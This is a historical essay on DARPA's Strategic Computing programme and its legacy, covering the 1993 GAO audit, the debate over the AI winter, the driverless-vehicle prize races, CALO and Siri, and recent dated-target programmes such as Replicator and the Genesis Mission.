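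By 1987 DARPA's staff were helping to write the national strategy for high-performance computing, with Squires as executive secretary of the report. A fuller plan in 1989 proposed new money for computers, software, networks and training. It justified the fastest machines by citing "grand challenges", scientific problems too large for existing computers, such as predicting climate change, designing drugs and understanding nuclear fusion. Senator Al Gore championed the idea in Congress. The Bush White House resisted at first, again because it disliked industrial policy, but Bush signed the High-Performance Computing Act on 9 December 1991.

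Roland and Shiman describe the grand challenges as problems collected to fit a solution that Squires already had. This is accurate about DARPA's part in the change, but climate scientists and weapons laboratories had wanted more computing power before Squires had any to offer. Their problems also suited parallel machines, which made the new programme less risky than the old one. However, it was harder to say when the new programme would be finished, because "understanding global climate change" has no clear test of completion, unlike building a machine that performs a trillion operations a second.

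### The audit of 1993

In 1993 DARPA had $275 million for its new high-performance computing programme, more than twice the most that Strategic Computing had received in any year. Rival manufacturers complained that the agency was buying from favoured companies, and the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to investigate. GAO interviewed officials, researchers and six computer companies, and published its findings in May 1993.

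GAO's auditors found that DARPA had helped laboratories obtain 44 computers from Intel and 24 from Thinking Machines, both of which it had paid to develop the machines. It had arranged no major purchase from the two companies' main rivals at the time. DARPA had a reasonable case for helping, because ordinary government purchasing could take two or three years, by which time a new generation of machines would be out. Other agencies, such as NASA and the Navy, paid for many of the computers themselves. But researchers and manufacturers told GAO that two or three machines were enough to test a new design. The rest were mainly for learning what parallel computers could do, and rival designs would have suited that purpose just as well. *GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research* (Osuna and Weingarten, 1993) reported that the auditors had cleared the agency of more serious accusations of misconduct.

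The finding about software was more serious for the programme's goals. DARPA had promised a thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996. The auditors thought the hardware could probably reach a trillion operations a second by then, but they wrote that "software remains too primitive to make massively parallel processing systems useful". Programmers often had to decide how the processors should exchange data, and had few tools for finding mistakes. The new machines had beaten conventional supercomputers on only a few applications. DARPA officials replied that they had invested substantially in software and funded most of the prominent researchers. The auditors accepted this but said scientists still lacked reliable systems. Squires had contributed to the imbalance in 1986 by cutting software to protect the prototypes.

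GAO also found that the machines were hard to compare. A NASA official had heard opinions of the latest Connection Machine ranging from "terrific" to "atrocious", with no figures to support either. DARPA opposed a single set of test programs because the designs differed too much for one to be fair. This was a real difficulty, but in 1983 DARPA's planners had promised to run the same tests on all their prototypes and develop the best. By 1993 the agency had also spent six years testing rival speech recognisers, which also differed in design, on the same recordings.

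The committee had asked about the distribution of computers, contact with researchers and the balance between hardware and software, but not about what had happened to machine intelligence, although the last of the 1983 objectives was due that year. The audit mentions Strategic Computing mainly as the origin of DARPA's work on parallel computers.

DARPA dismissed Squires in August 1993. Thinking Machines, which had led the market for parallel supercomputers in 1990 with sales of $65 million, was losing money by 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Two months later the HPCC Program (1994), the federal effort that had absorbed Squires's work, sent Congress a list of its successes. The first was that more than a dozen research centres were operating over 100 of the new machines, which does not measure how many problems the machines had solved.

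Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, when its line disappeared from DARPA's budget. The agency had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it and published no list of the objectives the program had met.

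## What the programme was judged to have achieved, 1993 to the present

DARPA paid for a history of Strategic Computing but later withdrew its support. In 1992, while the programme was still running, an adviser to the agency approached Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, who wrote the history with Philip Shiman. Most later judgements of the programme rely on their book, published in 2002.

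### The commissioned history and the final cost

Stephen Squires, whose office was paying for the history, wanted the historians to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues, but they wanted documents to check the interviews against. The first contract took eight months to settle, because Duke offered the historians' "best effort" while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that the agency could accept or reject. A second contract, in February 1995, required approval before publication. Howard Frank, who had succeeded Squires, then decided to cancel the project because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against the agency. He relented, then changed his mind again. The money ran out before the book was finished, though losing the contract probably made the book more independent.

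Roland and Shiman saw more than an outsider could have obtained by request, but DARPA never gave them full access. The computing office had lost many of its files when the agency moved buildings, and the historians found better documents in former employees' attics and garages than at the agency. Participants dismissed one document as written to please Congress and, when the historians asked, could not name any programme document that could be taken at face value.

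The interviews were also limited because most participants would not criticise one another on the record. Roland also became friends with Clinton Kelly, who had managed the land vehicle, and he knew Allen Sears, who managed speech research, from the Naval Academy. The book still criticises Kelly's demonstrations harshly. It rates speech research more favourably than the test results justify, though there is no evidence that friendship was the reason.

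The historians never found an accounting of the programme's cost. In May 1998 Roland filed a freedom of information request, and two months later the Defense Department sent two undated lists of payments. One came to $41,817,979.00 for 1983–1986 and the other to $958,599,796.68 for 1984–1993, for a total of $1,000,417,775.68. The lists don't show whether the money was spent or only committed. The historians also heard that money for secret programmes had moved both into and out of the budget. A former DARPA official guessed that the two flows roughly cancelled out.

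The total is also a little hard to reconcile with the annual budgets. If DARPA received the planned $50 million in 1984, funding to the end of 1988 came to about $468 million, which leaves $532 million for the last five years. Funding peaked at $132 million in 1988, so the 1989 figure cannot have been higher, and the four years from 1990 must have averaged at least $100 million, yet funding was below that level by 1990. Either it rose again or the two sets of figures count different things, so the total can't be given more precisely than "about $1 billion".

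### A failed system or a useful pot of money

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". They judge it by the goal at the top of DARPA's pyramid, which required new chips, machines, AI software and applications to work together. They count at least eight short-lived attempts to manage this. Many of the parts still had to be invented, unlike those of Apollo.

The historians' rough guess that 85% of DARPA's attempts fail shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose an application needs four new components, each with an independent 15% chance of success. The chance of getting all four is

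$$0.15^4 \approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. If the same four components are separate projects, each useful by itself, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.85^4 \approx 0.48$$

A 1,000-word speech recogniser was much more likely to succeed than a robot scout. But research that looks respectable as a set of separate projects can look hopeless when judged as a single system.

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *ARPA and SCI* (2018), blames the technology more than the management. DARPA got its faster chips and parallel machines, but expert systems couldn't make good use of them. Neural networks could have, but Branwen cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying that computers were then thousands of times too slow for them and datasets thousands of times too small. The limits of the technology explain the failure of expert systems better than poor coordination does. Roland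 and Shiman come close to agreeing when they write that the programme went where the technology allowed.

It is easier to say in hindsight that the programme was premature. Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI at SRI and Stanford, writes in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (2009) that by the early 1980s expert systems and programs for understanding speech and images "were showing great promise", a common view among researchers then. But Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett warned in 1984 that vision and battle management were not ready, so DARPA could have recognised at least some of the weak parts early.

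Roland and Shiman also describe the programme more kindly, as "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base". On this view, any useful component counts in its favour. They think DARPA probably spent the money at least as effectively as other government research programmes, and more effectively than most, but they make no detailed comparison.

In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), a review of their book, John Alic raised the related problem that the book does not show how much DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the programme. Without that baseline, nobody can say what the extra money bought. Alic still thought it "misleading" to call the programme a failure, because there were few ways to measure success. Scientists judge research by whether they build on it, customers judge products by whether they buy them, and armed forces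 judge equipment by using it. Strategic Computing was partly research and partly development, so none of these tests covered all of it. Sales could also mislead, because about 90% of Connection Machines went to federal agencies or defence contractors and were therefore weak evidence of demand from other customers.

MOSIS, a service that made chips for researchers and students, is among the better evidence for the more favourable view of the programme. Users emailed their designs, and MOSIS put many designs into one production run to share the cost. According to *ARPA and SCI*, users could have a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars, and the service handled 1,880 projects in its peak year, 1989. The designs it helped to develop included early graphics chips and the MIPS processor. However, Robert Kahn had started funding MOSIS before Strategic Computing, so the programme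 deserves credit only for supporting it.

Jonathan Bowen, a computing professor, was less generous in Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004). He wrote that most people considered the programme a failure, and wondered what might have happened if it had supported networking instead of AI. He noted that Tim Berners-Lee had developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. But DARPA was already paying for network research separately. Barry Leiner, who managed that research, kept it out of Strategic Computing because he did not need the money and feared attracting Congress's attention. Berners-Lee's example also suggests that the web did not need a larger budget.

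More recently, Good Science Project has defended the ambitious applications. It argues that the land vehicle may have done more to shape research than the pilot's and naval systems combined, because trying to build it exposed the weaknesses of computer vision and brought Carnegie Mellon's Navlab into the programme. By 1995 a later Navlab had driven from Washington to San Diego, steering itself for 98% of the way. It had trouble in some conditions, such as at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

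This is good evidence for testing research on a real vehicle, but weaker evidence for the Denver demonstrations, since Navlab succeeded without a public schedule. Counting an application as a success whenever it reveals what researchers cannot yet do would also make the standard too easy to meet, because almost any failure would qualify.

### Did it cause an AI winter?

A harsher judgement is that Strategic Computing promised so much that its failure damaged the whole field. Some researchers feared this from the start. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a conference panel from the previous year at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to roll, Japan's Fifth Generation project would achieve nothing and every start-up would fail. Researchers would then rename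 their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people already called this prospect an "AI winter", but McDermott thought it unlikely.

Ronald Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected government funding to continue for some time because it was hard to start but tended to last. Roger Schank of Yale was more worried about large companies. Many had set up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. If those groups disappointed them, he said, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and government cuts would follow.

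The order of events fits Schank's account better than the claim that DARPA caused the crash. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of the LISP machine market to 1987 and the end of Strategic Computing's new AI spending to 1988. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office only in the autumn of 1987, so his cuts cannot have started the collapse.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that companies bought expert systems to save on experts and then had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost $5.9 million a year. Digital, which claimed to save more than $40 million, could afford that, but the same team would have wiped out the benefit for a company that saved $5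 million.

Businesses went on buying AI software, but few of the companies selling it made money. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) reports that sales by specialist AI companies more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, but dozens of companies entered the market and then left it. Four large companies with public accounts lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over six years.

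Research funding held up better than the phrase "AI winter" suggests. The Commerce Department estimated that the federal government spent about $150 million a year on AI research from 1989 to 1994, with about $125 million of that coming from the Defense Department. Total funding from all sources stayed just above $200 million a year from 1990. Schwartz's office had cut its spending on AI and robotics by about $16 million between 1987 and 1989. This was a serious loss for the affected laboratories, but it equalled only about a tenth of annual federal spending in the years that followed.

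These figures start too late to show the full drop from the boom years, and the two sources may define AI differently. Inflation also erodes a flat budget, and the Commerce Department found that basic research was shrinking relative to applied work. Federal funding for computer science as a whole reached almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Academies. AI's share of computing research funding may therefore have fallen even though its own budget was stable.

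AI's reputation suffered. Haigh shows in Communications of the ACM that books mentioned AI less than a third as often in 2010 as at its 1980s peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. But neither measure separates the effect of Strategic Computing from that of the failed companies. Haigh also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline was not worldwide.

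The programme probably did more to inflate the boom than to end it. DARPA bought LISP machines, hired two of the best-known expert-system companies and told Congress that much larger systems were on the way. This helped raise expectations the companies could not meet. The high cost of maintaining expert systems would have caused trouble even if the land vehicle had worked.

### Japan and Britain

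Japan and Britain started similar programmes at about the same time. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry ran from 1982, aimed to build parallel computers that could reason logically and communicate with people in ordinary language. Britain's Alvey programme, named after the chairman of the committee that proposed it, paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers.

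| | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years from 1983 | 10 years from 1982 | 5 years from 1983 |
| Budget | $1 billion | $400 million | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| Average per year | $100 million | $40 million | £70 million, or about $105 million at 1983 exchange rates |
| Main purpose | Machine intelligence and military applications | Computers that reason and understand language | A more competitive British computing industry |

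The project that had alarmed the other two governments was therefore the cheapest, excluding what Japanese companies spent on their own. It produced parallel machines for logical reasoning, but few companies wanted them, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. *ARPA and SCI* reports that most Western assessments call the project a failure, or at least not very productive. Roland and Shiman judge it a little more favourably, saying that it strengthened computing research in Japan.

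Britain arranged for researchers at Sussex and Manchester universities to evaluate Alvey while it was under way. In their official evaluation, published in 1991, they found that the programme had met many of its technical aims and persuaded companies and universities to work together, but had not achieved its main purpose of making the industry competitive. They could reach such a clear conclusion partly because they could check this economic purpose separately from the research.

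Roland and Shiman give one of the more favourable verdicts on Strategic Computing by comparing it with Japan's failed Fifth Generation project. They write that if the programme was America's answer to the Fifth Generation, it was "a great success", because the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. The Commerce Department's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, however, described the American lead as "eroding" and reported that Japan was ahead in nearly all aspects of fuzzy logic. This method allows a statement to be partly true, and manufacturers used it in cameras and washing machines.

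The two accounts measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of Strategic Computing. The Commerce Department surveyed companies and universities that wanted more federal money, so its respondents had a reason to sound worried. Japan's success with fuzzy logic owed little to the Fifth Generation's plan for logical reasoning machines. Roland and Shiman also credit chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry, among others, for the American lead. They add that even some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had already chosen the wrong approach. Robert Cooper thought so before he asked Congress for the money. If he was right, the United States would probably have stayed ahead without the programme.

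The comparison also shows how rivalry can make a promise seem more credible than it is. Congress in 1983 saw Japan's investment as a sign that intelligent machines might be close. But Japan's planners did not know how to build them either. All three governments relied on researchers who shared many assumptions, so their decisions to fund reasoning programs were not independent forecasts that such programs would work. The leading AI textbooks of the time mostly ignored neural networks, as Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM, and one from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences.

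Rivalry also made failure less damaging for the people who had made the promises. American officials could miss every target for machine intelligence and still say they had beaten Japan, as long as Japan missed its targets too.

### Should Congress require a review?

Roland and Shiman end by proposing that Congress require a review after any research programme of this size. They argue that agencies have to exaggerate to get money and then have a reason to hide what happened. Congress never asked for such a review of Strategic Computing, even during the 1993 audit.

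The main objection is that an agency expecting a public verdict on every project will choose safer ones. Roland's earlier history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aircraft research agency before NASA, illustrates the danger. According to Alic's summary of it in Issues in Science and Technology, NACA "self-destructed through excessive conservatism". The Commerce Department likewise found in 1994 that pressure to show results, as defence budgets fell, was moving AI money away from basic research.

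Neither example involves a review after a programme has ended. NACA became cautious for other reasons, and the researchers in the Commerce Department's survey were under pressure during their work. But Frank's fear that DARPA's enemies would exploit a critical history was realistic, and a manager who shared it might avoid risky projects from the start.

A review could reduce this problem by comparing results with the odds stated at the start. If an agency funds 20 independent projects and gives each a 15% chance of success, it should expect about three successes and 17 failures. At those odds, there is only about a 4% chance that all 20 would fail, so that result would give reviewers reason to ask whether the estimates had been too optimistic. The planners of 1983 gave no odds, so even a fair-minded reviewer in 1993 could not have told which failures DARPA had expected.

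The reviewers would also need records and independence from the agency. Britain appointed outside evaluators while Alvey was running, when they could still question the people involved and see the evidence. Roland and Shiman began their work only near the end of Strategic Computing, under a contract the agency could cancel.

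## Prize contests and performance targets, 1993–2022

Congress never asked DARPA to account for Strategic Computing. But five weeks after the programme ended, a new law required most federal agencies to set targets and report on them every year. DARPA later offered cash prizes for driverless vehicles, then gave contractors annual pass-or-fail tests. In 2018 it launched a $2 billion AI campaign with no overall deadline for any capability.

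### Yearly targets for research

The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* took effect on 3 August of that year. In it Congress complained that waste and inefficiency were undermining public confidence in federal programmes. Each agency had to produce three documents:

- a strategic plan with goals for at least five years
- an annual plan that turned those goals into targets for the year
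- an annual report on whether the agency had met them

The Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) of 1993 was the first statute to require most agencies to set performance targets and report their results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*. Such a law would have made it harder for DARPA to stop reporting on Strategic Computing after 1988. But agencies write their own targets, so a cautious agency can choose ones it is sure to meet.

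Research agencies had a more basic difficulty in measuring their results. The government spent more than $60 billion on research and development in 1996, yet GAO's *Measuring Performance* (1997) found no widely accepted way to assess what such spending produced. A committee of the National Academies then held workshops on the problem. Some people there thought agencies could quantify the useful results of any research each year, while others thought the best an agency could do was supply something that looked like an answer but meant nothing, such as a list of its top 100 discoveries.

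The National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) rejected both views. It considered yearly milestones suitable for applied research, such as work on cheaper solar power, where an agency can track the cost of solar cells. But the uses of basic research may take decades to appear. Physicists' work on atomic structure before the Second World War contributed to satellite navigation, which no one reviewing a single year of that work could have foreseen. For basic research, the report recommended that experts judge the quality of the work, its relevance to the agency and whether the country was among the leaders in the field. It warned that judging such work by its short-term usefulness would be "extremely destructive".

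This advice is sensible for an agency that knows which kind of research it is funding. In 1983 DARPA set target dates for computer vision as if it were applied research, and expert review might not have caught the mistake, because DARPA funded most of the experts. The committee recognised this risk and asked agencies to balance knowledge against independence when choosing reviewers.

### Three driverless races

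In 1999 Congress let DARPA award cash prizes, and a year later it set the armed forces a target of making one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To pursue that target, DARPA offered a $1 million prize to whoever built the fastest vehicle that could cross a desert course in under ten hours with nobody aboard and no remote control.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
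|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 52 miles of streets, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6, of which 4 within the limit |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |
| Prize money | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $3.5 million, for the first three |

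In the first race, in 2004, one vehicle hit a fence, another reversed when it encountered sagebrush, and some never moved. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again 19 months later. Its staff visited 118 teams, tested 43 vehicles on a racetrack and let 23 start. They closed the area around the route in July and gave teams the exact course two hours before the start, so nobody could practise on it. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that all but one of the 23 got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

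The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that Stanford University had fitted with five laser scanners, a colour camera and radar. Its software combined their signals into a map of where the ground looked drivable and used it to set direction and speed. The team relied heavily on machine learning. It had a rough version of the whole system driving in the desert by December 2004, ten months before the race.

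One finisher would have been weak evidence that such vehicles were reliable. Suppose a vehicle breaks down at random, on average once every $m$ miles. Its chance of completing the course is

$$e^{-132/m}$$

which is about 5% for a vehicle that fails every 44 miles. If all 23 starters had been that bad, there would still have been a 69% chance that at least one got to the end. Five finishers would have been very unlikely, though, so the 2005 result does show that the best vehicles were better than that on this kind of terrain.

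The 2007 race moved to the streets of a disused air base in California. The vehicles had to obey traffic law, merge, park and take their turn at junctions while sharing the roads with 30 cars driven by professionals. Teams received a map two days ahead, but they learned which points to visit only five minutes before they started. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, won by about 19 minutes.

The count of six finishers is generous, because only three finished within the time limit and without human help. The Engineer's *Boss wins the race* reported that the vehicles from Cornell and MIT exceeded the time limit. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, add that these two and the University of Pennsylvania's vehicle needed some human help. Urmson and his co-authors built Boss and are frank about its faults. Its software had to recover from errors 17 times, and bugs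 twice made it treat an empty lane as blocked by traffic, so it turned round and drove two unnecessary miles. They also note that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

In the Denver demonstrations of the 1980s, a single contractor drove a road it knew well, and DARPA changed the targets along the way. In the races, competitors drove the same unseen course under one published rule, which made the events a shared test as well as a show. The races were easier in one respect, because the desert vehicles had satellite positioning and a route file showing roughly where to drive.

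### Who pays when nobody wins

Under a research contract, the sponsor pays whether or not the work succeeds, but a prize shifts most of that risk to the entrants. DARPA kept its $1 million prize in 2004. Carnegie Mellon had spent $3.5 million on its vehicle, according to Science News Explores' *Robots on a Rocky Road*, so it would have lost money even if it had won.

DARPA spent $7.8 million to run the 2005 race, about four times the $2 million prize, and would have spent nearly all of that $7.8 million even if no vehicle had finished. Including the prize, the total was $9.8 million, less than the $13 million or more that DARPA had paid for the first phase of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, without adjusting for inflation.

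The entrants' spending is harder to estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* cites NASA's experience that teams competing for a $2 million purse invested about $250,000 to $500,000 each. If the 43 semi-finalists of 2005 spent at that rate, they spent $11–22 million in total, more than DARPA did. Few could have justified that spending by the prize money. If the 23 finalists were equally good, each had a 4.3% chance of winning $2 million, an expected value of about $87,000. They competed for other reasons, such as publicity, sponsorship or interest in the problem, and a prize works poorly for a problem that offers none of these.

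A failed race also embarrasses a sponsor less than a failed demonstration. Newspapers called the 2004 race a failure, and some people thought DARPA looked foolish, but the agency had said only what it would pay for and had not promised Congress that anyone would finish. If a contractor's vehicle had stopped after 7 miles of a 142-mile demonstration, the whole programme would have been at risk.

But prizes pay nothing for a good idea that loses, and they provide no advance funding for groups without sponsors. Rivals may also duplicate each other's work, although DARPA reduced secrecy by publishing every team's technical paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* cites the view that prizes cannot replace long-term basic research, and notes there is little information on how well they work. The driverless races depended on earlier research of that kind. DARPA barred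 teams from charging their costs to government contracts, but Carnegie Mellon had been building robot vehicles with public money since before Navlab.

DARPA itself moved partway back to contracts. For the 2007 race it offered development grants of up to $1 million a team, and eleven teams won them, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from Princeton's team, PAVE. The grants could therefore have totaled $11 million, three times the eventual prize money. The notice also said that Congress had let DARPA's power to award prizes lapse and that winners would get only trophies. The cash prizes were back by race day, but teams had spent part of the time before then working for prizes that DARPA could not guarantee.

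The races had a large effect on industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, recalls that Google's co-founder Larry Page was in the crowd in 2005 and later persuaded him to start the company's self-driving car project, now Waymo. Most of Thrun's early staff there had competed in the races. DARPA said after the 2007 race that the technology could reach the battlefield on Congress's timetable, but in 2015 the armed forces were still far from the target of making one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned.

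### An assistant that had to learn

In 2003, while planning the first race, DARPA also started the Personalized Assistant that Learns program to develop software that could do the work of an executive assistant: sort email, arrange meetings, prepare documents and anticipate what its user would need next. SRI led one team, whose system was called CALO, and Carnegie Mellon at first led the other. CALO alone involved more than 400 researchers and is usually reported to have cost about $150 million over five years.

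Each year the complete system had to pass a "go/no-go" test, which decided whether the work could continue. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) explain in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that the test measured how much the system improved after a week of learning. This kept the team from passing by writing extra rules by hand, which was how expert systems had made almost all their progress. If a system scored 60 before the week and 75 after it, extra rules worth ten points would raise both scores and leave the gain at 15. However, a system that started with a high score had less room to improve.

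Brachman and his co-authors call the process "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", though they think the pressure also produced new insights. Brachman directed the DARPA office when the programme began, and Gunning, one of the co-authors, was a programme manager there for most of the programme.

Siri came out of this work indirectly. Adam Cheyer, SRI's chief architect, used CALO every day and built lighter versions of it, including a toolkit called Active Ontologies. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI paid to turn this into a prototype assistant for the iPhone and set up Siri, Inc. to sell it. The company released a free app in February 2010, and Steve Jobs called a few weeks later. Apple bought the company and, in 2011, built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

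Cheyer believes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA. Siri did run on a toolkit from the project, but it left out most of what the annual tests had measured. The Command Post of the Future, a DARPA system of the late 1990s for Army commanders, had a similar outcome. The Army adopted its shared displays, but its speech, gesture and heavier reasoning components never reached users. A sponsor that judged either project only by its original targets would have missed the most useful result.

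### Technology readiness levels

Governments also wanted to compare how close different technologies were to use. NASA devised a scale for this in the 1970s and later expanded it to nine "technology readiness levels", which the Defense Department adopted in the early 2000s. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. By level 4, they have made the parts work together in a laboratory, and by level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those of its intended use. Level 7 requires a prototype to work in the real setting, and level 9 requires success on actual missions.

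Stanley's software would have been at about level 4 if it had only sorted recorded pictures of desert into drivable and undrivable ground. The vehicle was at level 6 when it finished the 2005 race, because DARPA had chosen the route to resemble a military supply run. Carrying supplies for a real unit would have taken it to level 7 or beyond.

The vehicle's rating can change in ways that the rating of a valve or a heat shield seldom does. It holds only for the desert. On a street with pedestrians, the same vehicle would have dropped back to level 4 or lower with no change to its parts. Conditions can also change where the system already works, for example when someone cuts the grass beside a road. Engineers who retrain a system on new data may fix one fault and introduce another, so earlier tests no longer fully apply.

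In 2020 Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested rating an AI technology on the scale separately for each degree of generality, so that an assistant with a few fixed commands could be rated at level 9 and one able to handle any request far lower. In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a version for machine learning that returns a project to an earlier level when new data or a new use undermines its tests. Both changes make the scale more accurate, but they remove the single number that had made it attractive to budget officials.

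### AI Next

DARPA returned to a broad AI programme in September 2018, when it announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. It divided the history of AI into waves, the first based on handwritten rules, as in expert systems, and the second on statistical learning from large amounts of data. DARPA intended AI Next to produce a third wave, in which machines would understand context, explain themselves and adapt to new situations, and so become partners rather than tools.

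The ambition was close to that of 1983, but the commitments were much looser. The $2 billion covered existing programmes as well as new ones, and DARPA set no deadline for building a third-wave machine. Individual projects did have deadlines; small exploratory ones, for instance, had 18 months to show that an idea was feasible.

The campaign became several separate programmes, including Explainable AI, which was already running, and Machine Common Sense. They produced research and software, but the largest advance of those years came from companies that trained much bigger neural networks on much more text, which was second-wave work under DARPA's own scheme. By the end of 2022 the resulting chatbots could explain an answer and follow the context of a conversation, though not reliably. In 2023 DARPA moved on to a successor called AI Forward.

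## Dated targets in government AI programmes, 2023–2026

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced an AI programme with a numerical target and a deadline, which DARPA had avoided with AI Next. Britain, China and the US Energy Department set dated targets of their own in 2025. Most of these targets are for money raised, units delivered or the number of people using AI, whereas nearly all the targets of 1983 were for what machines would be able to do. An army could now meet its targets for drone spending, delivery and use even if the drones could not spot a target in fog.

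### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced that a programme called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were to be "attritable", which Brookings (2025) explained as cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, ran the programme.

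Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the unit had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The goal of "multiple thousands" required at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means at most 999, so the Pentagon delivered less than half the minimum.

Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Replicator's former director, T.S. Allen, nevertheless considered the mission accomplished. People disagree because they count differently. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the programme had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. Maher describes the goal as procuring thousands of drones, while DefenseScoop describes it as fielding them. The contracts go most of the way towards meeting a goal of ordering drones, but drones on order do not yet count towards a goal of getting them to troops.

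Suppose the Pentagon orders 1,000 drones, receives 300, and gives 100 of those to a unit that has trained with them. An official could accurately report that the programme had reached 100%, 30% or 10% of its target, depending on whether the official counted drones ordered, delivered or issued to a trained unit.

The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), so nobody outside the government can settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) relies on a single former defence official for its figure of "hundreds". The service also asks whether Congress is getting enough information about the programme. Public testimony did not help much, because its wording could fit almost any number. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of military spending, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling Congress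 in June 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides towards" fielding multiple thousands of systems.

Replicator's second purpose was to find a repeatable way of buying new weapons quickly. The Belfer Center at Harvard sees both purposes in the name, and the programme's supporters told The Washington Times that it had succeeded at the second, which they considered more important. Two years is fast for a military purchase, so they may be right. But the second purpose had no number or date, and supporters stressed it more after the Pentagon had missed its target for the first. A fair test would compare the time from choosing a drone to delivering it with the time for similar purchases before 2023.

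Replicator 2, the programme's second phase, was announced in September 2024 and focused on defences against small drones. On 27 August 2025, as the deadline for the first phase arrived, Hegseth transferred Replicator 2's resources to a new joint task force, which made its first purchase in January 2026.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the dates that its planners set on 30 November:

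- guidance to the armed forces by 4 December 2026
- talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December
- a nominee for commander, for President Trump to consider, by 7 January 2027
- initial operation by 1 October 2027

These dates are easier to check than Replicator's target, but they are all for administrative steps, so the command could open on time without adding any drones. It might also open with fewer powers than Hegseth announced, because a new command of this kind needs legislation. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass any, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

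### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department was to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and use it to speed up research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) set the energy secretary a series of deadlines in days. The calendar dates below are calculated from those deadlines.

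| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers and networks available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" a working platform for at least one challenge |
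| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

Five of the six tasks are lists, plans, reviews or reports. The sixth, due within 270 days, calls for something that works, but the secretary is required only to "seek" to meet that deadline, subject to available funding.

The department identified 26 challenges, six more than the minimum. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought this was far too many and noted that the Manhattan Project, to which Trump had compared the mission, had one goal. The department's call for funding applications from research teams listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. Trump had set a minimum but no maximum, so the department could exceed its target by making the programme less focused.

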